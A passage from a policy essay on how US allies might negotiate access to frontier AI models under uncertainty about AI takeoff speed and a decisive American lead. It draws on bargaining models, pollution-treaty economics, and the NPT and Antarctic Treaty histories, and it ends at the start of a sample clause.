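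Anthropic instead estimates how much of its research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the exact share.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of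 the current acceleration.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning.

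Ten years of progress at the old pace would take a little over five years at 1.9 times that pace, or about seven at 1.4 times. Neither is a fast takeoff, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An ally should care more about whether the multiple is rising than about its current size, and METR's single comparison of two periods can't show whether it is.

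In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both could be true if AI's contribution only kept progress on trend as it became harder. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement, though the November remark may reflect newer models.

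Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At 80% reliability, the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. This is a strong objection to predicting the date of a takeoff from benchmark charts. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate of acceleration, because that estimate compares a company's scores with its own earlier scores. However, METR also warns that its result may not apply to work without clear answers.

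Models of takeoff have recently begun to predict a slightly slower one. The AI Futures Project used to assume that a company could benefit from a better training method at once. Its model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with that method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But the model leaves out any automation of chip design and production, and the project thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

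One forecast adjusts for both kinds of omission when estimating the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. It sets a minimum of six months for a quarter of its simulated takeoffs, to allow for unknown bottlenecks, and a maximum of five years or less for half of them, to allow for automated hardware. These limits are judgements, not measurements, but they show why a government should plan for anything from months to several years.

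Superintelligence might not require smarter individual models. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, describes a scenario in which the number of human-level AIs starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. The paper's threshold for superintelligence is roughly what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years, and 100 million such AIs might meet it. This route depends on a huge expansion of computing power, so countries that supply chips and electricity would have more time to bargain than in a takeoff driven by software alone.

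Factories will probably expand more slowly than software improves. Forethought estimates that after AGI the world's physical capital would take about a year to double. An ally whose leverage comes from machines and materials may therefore keep that leverage longer than one that offers research talent, which AI could replace first.

### What an ally can see from outside

Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves, and their strongest models are increasingly unavailable to outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites more than two dozen sources who say Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

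The companies had already begun to hold models back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. That month, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release. An unreleased model is not always a great leap, however. Anthropic said that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

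If American companies kept their best models in-house for six months while Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a four-month American lead in public models would mean a real lead of ten months. An ally that relied on public benchmarks would also learn of each American advance six months late, and so have six months less warning. Chinese companies may hold models back too, in which case the public figure could be about right.

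Secrecy also makes a slow year for new products hard to interpret. Progress may have stalled, or the newest models may be so capable that their makers are afraid to sell them. An ally can sometimes tell which is true from what the unreleased models produce. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. This was public evidence that Anthropic had a much better model than those it was selling.

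Independent evaluators see more. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a study of catastrophic risks. But even evaluators can report late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later, which would be almost a third of a year-long takeoff.

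The following developments should change an ally's estimates.

| Observation | How the ally's estimates should change |
| --- | --- |
| AI completes far more research tasks of a day or longer without help, on an unchanged mix of tasks | Earlier date, faster takeoff |
| Progress at several companies, measured on the same index, runs well above 15 points a year | Earlier date, faster takeoff |
| Researchers still supply most of the important ideas for new models | Later date, slower takeoff |
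| Companies hold their best models back for longer | Larger lead than public scores suggest, less warning |
| Evaluators lose access, or companies redact more of their findings | Less warning, and less confidence in every other estimate |
| Chinese or downloadable models match the best American internal models within a few months | Decisive lead less likely |
| One American company pulls far ahead of its American rivals | Decisive lead more likely, and worse terms for buyers |
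| Washington stops American companies from selling advanced AI services to friendly countries | Decisive lead over allies much more likely |
| American factories begin to replace machines or materials that the ally supplies | Earlier loss of that ally's leverage, whatever happens to AI |
| The United States limits the training of new models | Later date, though secret projects become a greater worry |

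The ban on sales would be the clearest of these signals, but by then the ally would have little left to bargain with. The figures on research tasks should change much earlier, but they are easy to misread, since a company that learns to delegate better can report the same rise as one whose AI has improved. A government could reduce that problem by asking the companies to repeat a fixed set of tasks every few months and share the results in confidence. This would reveal less about their methods than giving the government access to the models would.

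## What a leader will offer while it is also uncertain

Washington sees more of this evidence than London or Seoul does, but it doesn't know whether the United States will gain a decisive lead or China will get there first. According to an old argument in political economy, this uncertainty should make Washington easier to bargain with, because people agree more easily on a fair rule when they don't know how it will affect them.

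Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in a 1985 book about how societies choose their constitutions. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, quotes their claim that someone in this position will favour arrangements whose results are broadly acceptable wherever that person ends up. Buchanan's standard example, according to the economics website Econlib, is accident liability. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so nearly everyone can accept the same rule. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine not knowing their place in society, whereas the people Buchanan describes, like governments, really don't know their future.

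### Two contenders for the lead

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* applies the idea to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments have the logarithmic preferences described earlier, so they value every tenfold increase equally. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases. An even chance of gaining all four is worth as much as a guaranteed two, which would give each government 100 units. If they instead agree to share equally, each gets 5,000.

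More generally, a government with a chance p of winning values its gamble at 10^(4p) units. The joint gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received as much as its gamble is worth:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Front-runner's chance of winning | Least the front-runner would accept | Least the other side would accept | Joint gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
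| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes very lopsided as the odds approach certainty. Once the front-runner's chance is above about 92%, its gamble is worth more than the 5,000 it would get from an even split, so it will refuse one. Both sides therefore accept an even split only while the American chance is between about 8% and 92%.

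The joint gain can rise or fall as evidence comes in, but on average it can only fall. If both governments use evidence properly, today's estimate of each side's chance already reflects everything they expect to learn, so the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's. But the joint gain drops more when the front-runner pulls ahead than it rises when the other side catches up by the same amount. Suppose the American chance is 80%, and next year's evidence will move it to either 70% or 90%, with equal odds. The joint gain, now 8,409, will become 9,353 at 70% or 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685.

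The paper concludes that both sides should settle early, although the stronger one has a reason to hold out. If they always divided the joint gain equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by settling at 80%. By waiting, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at about 6,091. China would get 4,211 by settling now but values waiting at only about 3,759. China could therefore offer the United States 6,150 units to settle today and keep 3,850, and both would do better than by waiting.

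These figures also show that the two sides can lose much less from delay than the average fall of 724 in the joint gain. A deal next year would still divide the full 10,000 units, so they would lose only some certainty about their shares, which is worth about 150 units between them. They would lose far more if delay meant they never made a deal.

The joint gain comes entirely from caution. A government that valued every unit equally would see almost no difference between an even chance of 10,000 and a certain 5,000, so it would have no reason to share. Under milder caution, where value rises with the square root of resources, the joint gain at even odds is 4,900, and an even split is acceptable to both sides only if each has between about a 30% and 70% chance of winning. Even a very cautious government would agree to the split only if it believed the winner would hand over half of what it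 won.

### An ally has no equal gamble to trade

Britain has no realistic chance of gaining a decisive lead, so it can't offer the United States a share of its winnings. Britain loses most of its leverage if the United States wins, and will probably be even worse off if China does. It also can't do much to insure the United States against defeat, because if China won, it might control whatever Britain had promised to share.

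But an ally can sometimes improve the leader's chance of winning. The Netherlands, for example, could supply machines to American chipmakers and refuse to sell them to China. Suppose an ally's help raises the American chance from p to q, and the winner still gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. A leader with logarithmic preferences would be willing to promise the ally up to this share of its winnings:

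1 − 10^(−4(q − p)/q)

A leader that looked only at averages would promise at most (q − p)/q.

| Leader's chance without help | Leader's chance with help | Largest share, cautious leader | Largest share, averages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 57% | 9% |
| 90% | 95% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the leader is as uncertain as it can be about winning, but the ally's help makes no difference, so the ally gets nothing. An ally benefits from the leader's uncertainty only while the leader needs its help to win.

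An ally should not expect to get 57%, because that figure depends on extreme caution and is the most the leader would give, not the share it would choose to offer. Even when the leader is also uncertain, an ally's terms would depend heavily on how easily the leader could replace it. If Japan and South Korea could supply the same chips, Washington could buy from whichever asked for less. Forethought expects deals made in shared ignorance to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power, which may be true of deals between two equal contenders.

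The ally may also lose its chance of a deal before China does. When the American chance of winning reaches 95%, the United States still has a lot to gain from an agreement with China, because it could lose. By then, American factories may have replaced the ally's machines, leaving the ally with nothing to offer that would affect the result.

A deal between the United States and China could make allies worse off. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that early deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs them and hurt nobody else. But if the United States could count on half of future resources without winning a race, it would have less reason to reward Japan or the Netherlands for helping it win. It might still need them to deter China from breaking the deal, so they might keep some leverage.

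Allies might do better by making this kind of deal with each other. Nobody knows whether AI will first reduce the need for Dutch machines, Korean memory chips or British researchers. Suppose the Netherlands and South Korea each have an even chance of bargaining for 0.50 of some benefit or only 0.05. With logarithmic preferences, each values that gamble as much as a certain 0.16. If exactly one of them will lose its leverage and they agree to share what they obtain equally, each is sure of 0.275. If their chances of losing leverage are independent, the agreement is worth 0.21 to each. If the same breakthrough would remove both countries' leverage, sharing does not help.

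### The evidence from environmental treaties

Economists have studied the veil of uncertainty most closely in models of pollution treaties, which, like AI agreements, no court can force a country to join. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are more alike before they know how much each will benefit from less pollution, so they are more likely to form a coalition if they negotiate early. Better scientific information may therefore do more harm than good.

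We can check this by hand with the payoff used in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009). Each country receives its own benefit rate times the total pollution cuts by all countries, minus half the square of its own cuts. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

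Suppose three countries will have benefit rates of 1, 2 and 3, but none knows which rate it will have, so each expects a rate of 2. If all three join the treaty, each cuts pollution by 6 and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18. In the model, indifferent countries join by assumption, so all three join.

Once they know their rates, the same treaty gives them 0, 18 and 36. The first country would get 10.5 by leaving, so it leaves. The second then does better alone than in a treaty with the third, and cooperation collapses. The three countries end up with 29 in total instead of 54.

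A payment can prevent this collapse. If the third country gives the first country 10.5 of its 36, it keeps 25.5, which is more than the 22.5 it would get by leaving. All three countries then stay in, even though they know exactly who benefits most.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the model to any number of countries. With four or more, the stable treaty has three members if countries sign without knowing their own benefits, but only two if they learn them first. Payments can reverse this advantage of ignorance. In groups of ten or more that use payments, countries do better on average if they learn their benefits before signing, because more varied countries gain more from dividing the work efficiently.

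Ignorance also does no good when countries are unsure only about the size of a benefit that will be the same for all. They are equally willing to join before and after they learn, but without the information they cut pollution by too much or too little. When both the size and the distribution are uncertain, the 2009 paper finds that learning beats ignorance in groups of any size as long as countries can pay each other. Without payments, signing in ignorance is better than signing with full knowledge in groups of fewer than 29. *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) concludes that ignorance helps only in exceptional conditions. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, which also extends Na and Shin's model, finds that it makes little difference whether countries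 negotiate before or after they learn.

Kolstad is more favourable to ignorance, but measures something different, which is the payment that one of two negotiating countries would need from the other before it would cooperate. Kolstad treats this payment as the difficulty of reaching agreement, and finds that it is larger on average after the countries learn their benefits. For example, suppose their costs are the same and both expect a benefit rate of 0.5. Each then gains 0.125 by cooperating, so neither needs a payment. If they learn that their rates are 0.5 and 1, the first loses 0.25 by cooperating, so the second has to compensate it.

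Kolstad points out that direct payments between governments are politically awkward, but governments can disguise them as concessions on another subject. In one of Kolstad's examples, the United States may have given Canada generous terms over the development of the Columbia River in return for better support on defence. An ally could also accept a poor AI agreement if Washington made up for it in trade or military aid.

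History also gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty helps. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) describes research by the economist Richard Cooper on agreements to control infectious diseases. Cooper concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain. The countries in his research disagreed about which measures worked, so they were mainly uncertain about the size of the benefits. That kind of uncertainty does not help in Finus and Pintassilgo's models either.

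Doubt about who will gain can also block agreement when some people already know they will gain. Finus and Pintassilgo cite work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on trade reform. Suppose five industries vote on a reform. Two are certain to gain 10 each. Of the other three, one will gain 10 and two will lose 6 each, but nobody knows which. Each of these three expects to lose about 0.7, so they vote the reform down, although three of the five would gain from it and the total gain would be 18.

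The United States and its allies are in a similarly unequal position. They don't know how large the gains from AI will be, but they are fairly sure that the United States, not Japan or Canada, is the country that might pull decisively ahead. The results most favourable to ignorance therefore do not apply well to bargaining between them. The results on payments are more useful, but only up to a point. In the pollution example, the third country compensates the first because it still benefits from the first country's cuts after the uncertainty ends, but a leader that no longer needed its ally would have no such reason to keep paying.

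### When the two sides expect different futures

The models above assume that everyone has the same forecast. In practice, governments' forecasts often differ, which can make an agreement easier or harder to reach.

In the earlier case, an ally would lose 100 from a decisive lead and an agreement would prevent half of that loss, so the agreement is worth 50 to the ally if the lead arrives and nothing otherwise. Suppose that the leader would also lose 50 by honouring it, that both sides consider only average outcomes, and that the ally can't postpone its decision.

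| Ally's estimate of a decisive lead | Leader's estimate | Most the ally should give up | Least the leader should accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10% | 15 | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 30% | 5 | 15 |

In the first row, the ally expects a shift that the leader doubts. The ally thinks a price of 10 is low and the leader thinks it is generous, so they can sign. In the last row, the leader wants at least 15 for protection that the ally thinks is worth 5. The ally will see the agreement as badly overpriced, even if both governments are sincere.

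When both sides hold the same beliefs, as in the middle row, they can strike a bargain only if they differ in some other way. The ally may be more cautious and willing to concede more for insurance, or the agreement may burden the leader less than it benefits the ally. The second could easily be true of access to AI models, since supplying one more friendly country might require little of the United States but be very valuable to that country.

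An ally that doubts the shift will come could also offer Washington a promise that would matter only if it did, such as support for American proposals for governing advanced AI after a decisive lead. If the ally would lose 50 by keeping that promise and Washington would gain 50, an ally that put the chance of a lead at 10% would accept anything over 5 in return. If Washington put the chance at 30%, it would give up to 15.

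The ally may misjudge the value of what it is selling. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* cites the example of Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers at very low prices, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A government that needs money and thinks AI is overhyped could similarly sell important rights for too little.

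The reason the two sides disagree also matters. They may interpret the same evidence differently, or the leader may know something the ally doesn't. Suppose the ally thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington has secret evidence of rapid progress. A decisive lead is 60% likely if Washington has that evidence and 10% likely if it doesn't. The ally therefore estimates the overall chance of a lead at 30% and offers to give up 10 for the agreement.

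If Washington has the secret evidence, it expects to give up 30 under the agreement and refuses. If it doesn't, it expects to give up 5 and accepts. The ally therefore gets the agreement only when it is worth 5, half of what the ally gives up in return. Before making an offer, the ally should ask what it would learn if Washington accepted. A quick acceptance might mean that American officials don't expect a decisive lead, or that they don't intend to honour the agreement if they gain one.

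Even honest disagreement can lead to a bad deal. Kolstad's 2003 paper describes a study in which the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett used ten models of the world economy to examine what happens when governments coordinate their policies using the wrong model. The governments could end up considerably worse off than if they had made no agreement. When an ally and a leader both welcome a deal because their forecasts differ, at least one of those forecasts is wrong.

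If the ally has good reasons for expecting a shift that Washington doubts, it should also expect Washington to change its mind as the evidence comes in. In the first row of the table, the leader would accept 5 today but would want 15 if its estimate later rose to 30%. This gives the ally a reason to settle early even if its leverage isn't falling yet.

However, a leader that doubts the shift will also put less value on help in bringing it about. Washington is unlikely to offer much for chips or data centre sites whose main purpose is to win a race it doesn't take seriously. An ally should then offer something Washington wants anyway, such as money, military bases or trade concessions. The ally also has little reason to convince American officials that a decisive lead is close, unless its main bargaining asset is help with AI, which they would then value more.

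## Agreements that adjust as the facts come in

In most of the examples so far, an ally either signs a fixed promise or signs nothing, but real agreements can fall anywhere in between. Britain could sign for five years, or with a right to leave. It could accept terms that take effect only if AI reaches a certain level, exchange chips for access a little at a time, or pay now for the right to join later. These arrangements address different kinds of uncertainty, and most work much better if the ally still has some leverage when it needs to use them.

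### Fixed terms with a review

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why states might want an agreement they can renegotiate. Suppose two states don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits and can find out only by trying it. They can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period and renegotiate before the second. Renegotiating takes effort, but it lets them correct a lopsided division. The more uncertain the division, the more they gain from a short first term. They gain less if chance events hide the agreement's effects, because then they learn little from the first period.

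*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports strong support in its sample for the link between uncertainty and agreements with end dates. A short promise can also be easier to believe than a permanent one, because each side can expect the other to put up with the terms until they expire.

However, the 2001 model leaves out the ally's main problem, a shift in bargaining power. According to a summary on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), renegotiation in that model reflects only what the two sides have learned. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) examines the harder case, using the coffee trade.

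In 1962, coffee exporters and importers agreed on export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They settled the dispute by limiting the agreement's term, and the members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Between 1962 and 1983, Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

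Brazil was roughly like an ally whose leverage is declining, and it kept almost four-fifths of its share. But its rivals gained on it slowly, and a coffee cartel without Brazil would have been little use. An ally whose leverage collapsed between two renewals could expect much worse terms.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* raises the objection that if one side is stronger when a short agreement comes up for renewal, the new terms will reflect its strength. Suppose an ally needs access to American models for 20 years but signs for five, and the United States gains a decisive lead after three. Even if Washington honours its promise of 0.40 a year for the last two years of the agreement, the ally gets only 0.05 a year for the next 15. Its average over the 17 years after the shift is 0.09, compared with 0.05 if it had never signed.

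As the end date approaches, both sides can also race to strengthen their positions before they renegotiate. Washington might hurry to replace Dutch machines, for example, and the Netherlands might start withholding them. The agreement could then collapse before it expires.

Sometimes, though, countries will sign only a short-term agreement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. During a fast takeoff, the renegotiation alone could last longer than the ally's leverage.

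### Two treaties with a date for second thoughts

American allies have bargained over an end date before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), most countries were to give up nuclear weapons, while those that already had them promised only to pursue disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* traces the original 25-year limit to America's European allies.

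West German officials feared that the treaty would stop their industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland, which was not an American ally, argued that a permanent promise was hardly conceivable in a field changing so fast. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a term of X years that would renew automatically except for states that chose to leave.

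The Soviet Union refused to make leaving that easy. West Germany had wanted X to be five to ten years, but the final text set it at 25 years. After that, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

Italy had also suggested letting members leave after the first review, five years in. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records the American reply. Because the treaty banned making nuclear weapons but allowed members to stockpile plutonium, a member could prepare during the five years and then leave. Others might feel they had to prepare too, in case an unfriendly country was doing so. The Italian diplomat Rinaldo Petrignani said he had never quite understood the "eight months pregnant" argument until then.

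When the 25 years ended in 1995, the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no equal. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) shows that Washington then obtained the permanent, unconditional treaty that the two superpowers had failed to get in 1968. It had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, partly to bring in small states that it expected to win over. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, said the delegations used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now playing in Yankee Stadium. Countries that wanted faster disarmament gave up their only leverage over the nuclear powers in exchange for non-binding declarations.

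Many observers see the 1995 result as a real compromise, and Onderco credits much of it to America's network of diplomatic partners. Craig and colleagues reply that this network depended on American dominance. Either way, the members that still wanted concessions faced a much stronger United States at the review than at the signing.

The European allies did better, but the review was not the main reason. They had already dropped their objections, partly because Washington had given them military assistance and credible promises of protection. For most of that time, Washington also needed their help against the Soviet Union.

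The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides for a review after 30 years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains that the signatories included this provision partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that the provision arguably made the treaty possible. The 30 years ended in 1991, but no member called for a review. The treaty continued, and that year its members agreed to ban mining.

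The NPT required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, whereas the Antarctic Treaty continues unless its members act. An ally should prefer the Antarctic arrangement, because if an AI agreement expires in 2031, a stronger United States only has to wait for better terms. To get those terms under an agreement that continues until both sides change it, the United States has to break its word.

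### The right to leave

An exit clause protects an ally from being held to a worse deal than it could have got by waiting if no power shift happens. In the earlier example, the leader promises the ally 0.40. The ally could later bargain for 0.50 if there is no shift (a 40% chance), 0.30 after a moderate shift (40%) and 0.05 after a decisive one (20%). The next table adds exit rights to the fragile agreement, which the leader abandons after a decisive shift, and to the binding agreement, which the leader always honours.

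| | No shift | Moderate shift | Decisive lead | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Fragile, no exit right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Fragile, ally may leave | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Binding, no exit right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Binding, ally may leave | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Either side may leave freely | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

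The ally's exit right adds 0.04 to the average, all of it from the future in which no shift comes. After a decisive shift, the ally would not use the right, because leaving would bring it only 0.05. If the leader can also leave freely, it does so after either kind of shift, and the ally is no better off than if it had not signed.

Free exit makes more sense when neither side knows whom the agreement will favour. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies such agreements and gives the World Trade Organization as an example, since its members learn who benefits only as disputes arise. An ally has a much better idea of which side will want to leave an AI agreement. It therefore has an interest in making exit costly, while Washington has an interest in keeping it free. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to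 grow stronger gives something up when it agrees to make exit costly. Such a state will therefore want more in return.

The table assumes that an ally that leaves gets its old bargaining position back, which is optimistic if it has already handed over its chips. Paying in instalments helps. In the settle-or-wait example, an ally with a 90% chance of a warning should pay at most 6.9 for the agreement, which costs 10. Suppose it instead pays 1 a year for ten years, and can leave after the fifth year if it is clear by then that no lead is coming. It pays 5 in 70% of cases and 10 in the rest. That averages 6.5, which is below its limit of 6.9, so it should sign.

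The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, note that the member must explain its reasons but judges for itself whether they are sufficient. Italy and West Germany, which worried that NATO might dissolve, could therefore conclude that they would be free to leave the treaty if it did. An AI agreement could similarly free an ally from a promise not to supply China if Washington cut off the ally's access to models.

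An ally can also bargain with its right to leave an agreement. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026), published after the NPT's review conference failed this year, argues that Germany could lawfully leave the treaty in certain circumstances, or trade that freedom for credible security guarantees. This could work because Washington cares whether Germany builds nuclear weapons. A threat to leave an AI agreement would achieve little once American companies no longer needed anything from the ally.

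### Paying to break the rules for a while

Trade agreements often have an *escape clause*, which lets a government temporarily suspend a promise without ending the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want these clauses. They cannot predict when an industry at home will demand protection, and without a legal way to give in they might have to abandon the whole agreement. The penalty for using the clause must be large enough to stop governments from using it constantly, but small enough that they will accept it rather than leave.

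For example, suppose the US administration is pressed to reserve scarce computing power for American customers. Suspending an ally's access would be worth 5 to the administration in most bad years and 20 in a very bad one. Ending the agreement would cost it 12. If the fee for a suspension is 3, the administration will suspend access in every bad year. If the fee is 15, it will end the agreement in a very bad year, because ending it costs only 12. If the fee is 8, it will maintain access in most bad years and pay to suspend it in the very bad ones.

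The history of trade rules suggests that governments use an exception less often when it is more burdensome to use. A country that used the main escape clause in the postwar trade system had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome rules against "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards.

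Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach. They build on Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which finds that states bargain harder and longer over terms they expect to last. An escape clause makes the initial terms matter less, so an ally that is short of time might accept one even though it weakens the promise.

But Rosendorff and Milner's model has two identical countries, each of which pays the fee because it wants the other's cooperation later. They leave the case of unequal countries for future work. A decisive lead would remove the leader's reason to pay. If Washington lost only 2 by ending the agreement, instead of 12, it would leave rather than pay the fee of 8. An escape clause therefore helps with temporary political trouble in the United States, but not with a permanent loss of the allies' leverage.

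### Triggers, small steps and options

Calendar dates are a poor way to time an agreement when nobody knows when AI will transform the balance of power. Forethought suggests that some agreements on the use of space could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, and that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Allies could likewise agree to obligations on model access that begin when AI passes an agreed test.

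With a trigger, neither side has to predict when the shift will happen, and a leader that doubts it will happen should ask for little in return for agreeing to the trigger. But the two sides have to agree on a test, keep it secret and accept some false alarms. The agreement also fails if the leader reaches the threshold first and refuses to admit it.

Exchanging in small steps helps when an ally is unsure of the leader's intentions or of how fast power will shift. Suppose an ally will trade chips worth 10 for equipment and training worth 20, in ten equal steps, and delivers first at each step. If the leader stops after the ally's seventh delivery, the ally has given 7 and received 12. If the ally had delivered all its chips in advance, it would have given 10 for the same 12. Small steps work best when the ally receives things it can keep, because even years of access to a model may leave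 it with little once the access ends.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* lists the conditions for this kind of cooperation to last. Each side must see what the other is doing, no single betrayal can be decisive, and both must care enough about future steps. A side with a decisive lead no longer meets the last condition. The time between steps must also be much shorter than the power shift. If deliveries are yearly, a seven-month takeoff could begin and end between two of them.

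An ally unsure of the future price of an agreement can buy an option to join later, paying a small fee today for the right to buy a finished agreement at a fixed price. In the settle-or-wait example, an agreement costs 10 today and 20 after a warning. If a warning in time is 90% likely, the ally would use an option to buy at 10 in 27% of cases, saving 10 each time, so it should pay up to 2.7 for the option.

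An option can be worth more in a fast takeoff, because the ally doesn't have to start negotiating after the warning. If the average warning time is 7.5 months, an ally that can exercise its option in one month has an 88% chance of doing so in time, compared with a 20% chance of completing a 12-month negotiation. The option reduces the ally's expected cost from 25.0 under early settlement to 19.5 plus the fee, so the ally should pay up to 5.5 for it. In the very fast case, where only 15% of the protection survives, the option is worth at most 1.2.

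A leader close to a decisive lead may refuse to honor an option, since the ally will use it just when the leader most regrets having sold it. The ally would then lose the fee, but it would have given up much less than under a full agreement.

### A sample clause on access to frontier models

The following clause combines several of these devices.

> 1. The United States will ensure that the ally's government, hospitals, utilities and cyber defenders can buy access to every AI model that an American company sells, from the day it goes on sale.
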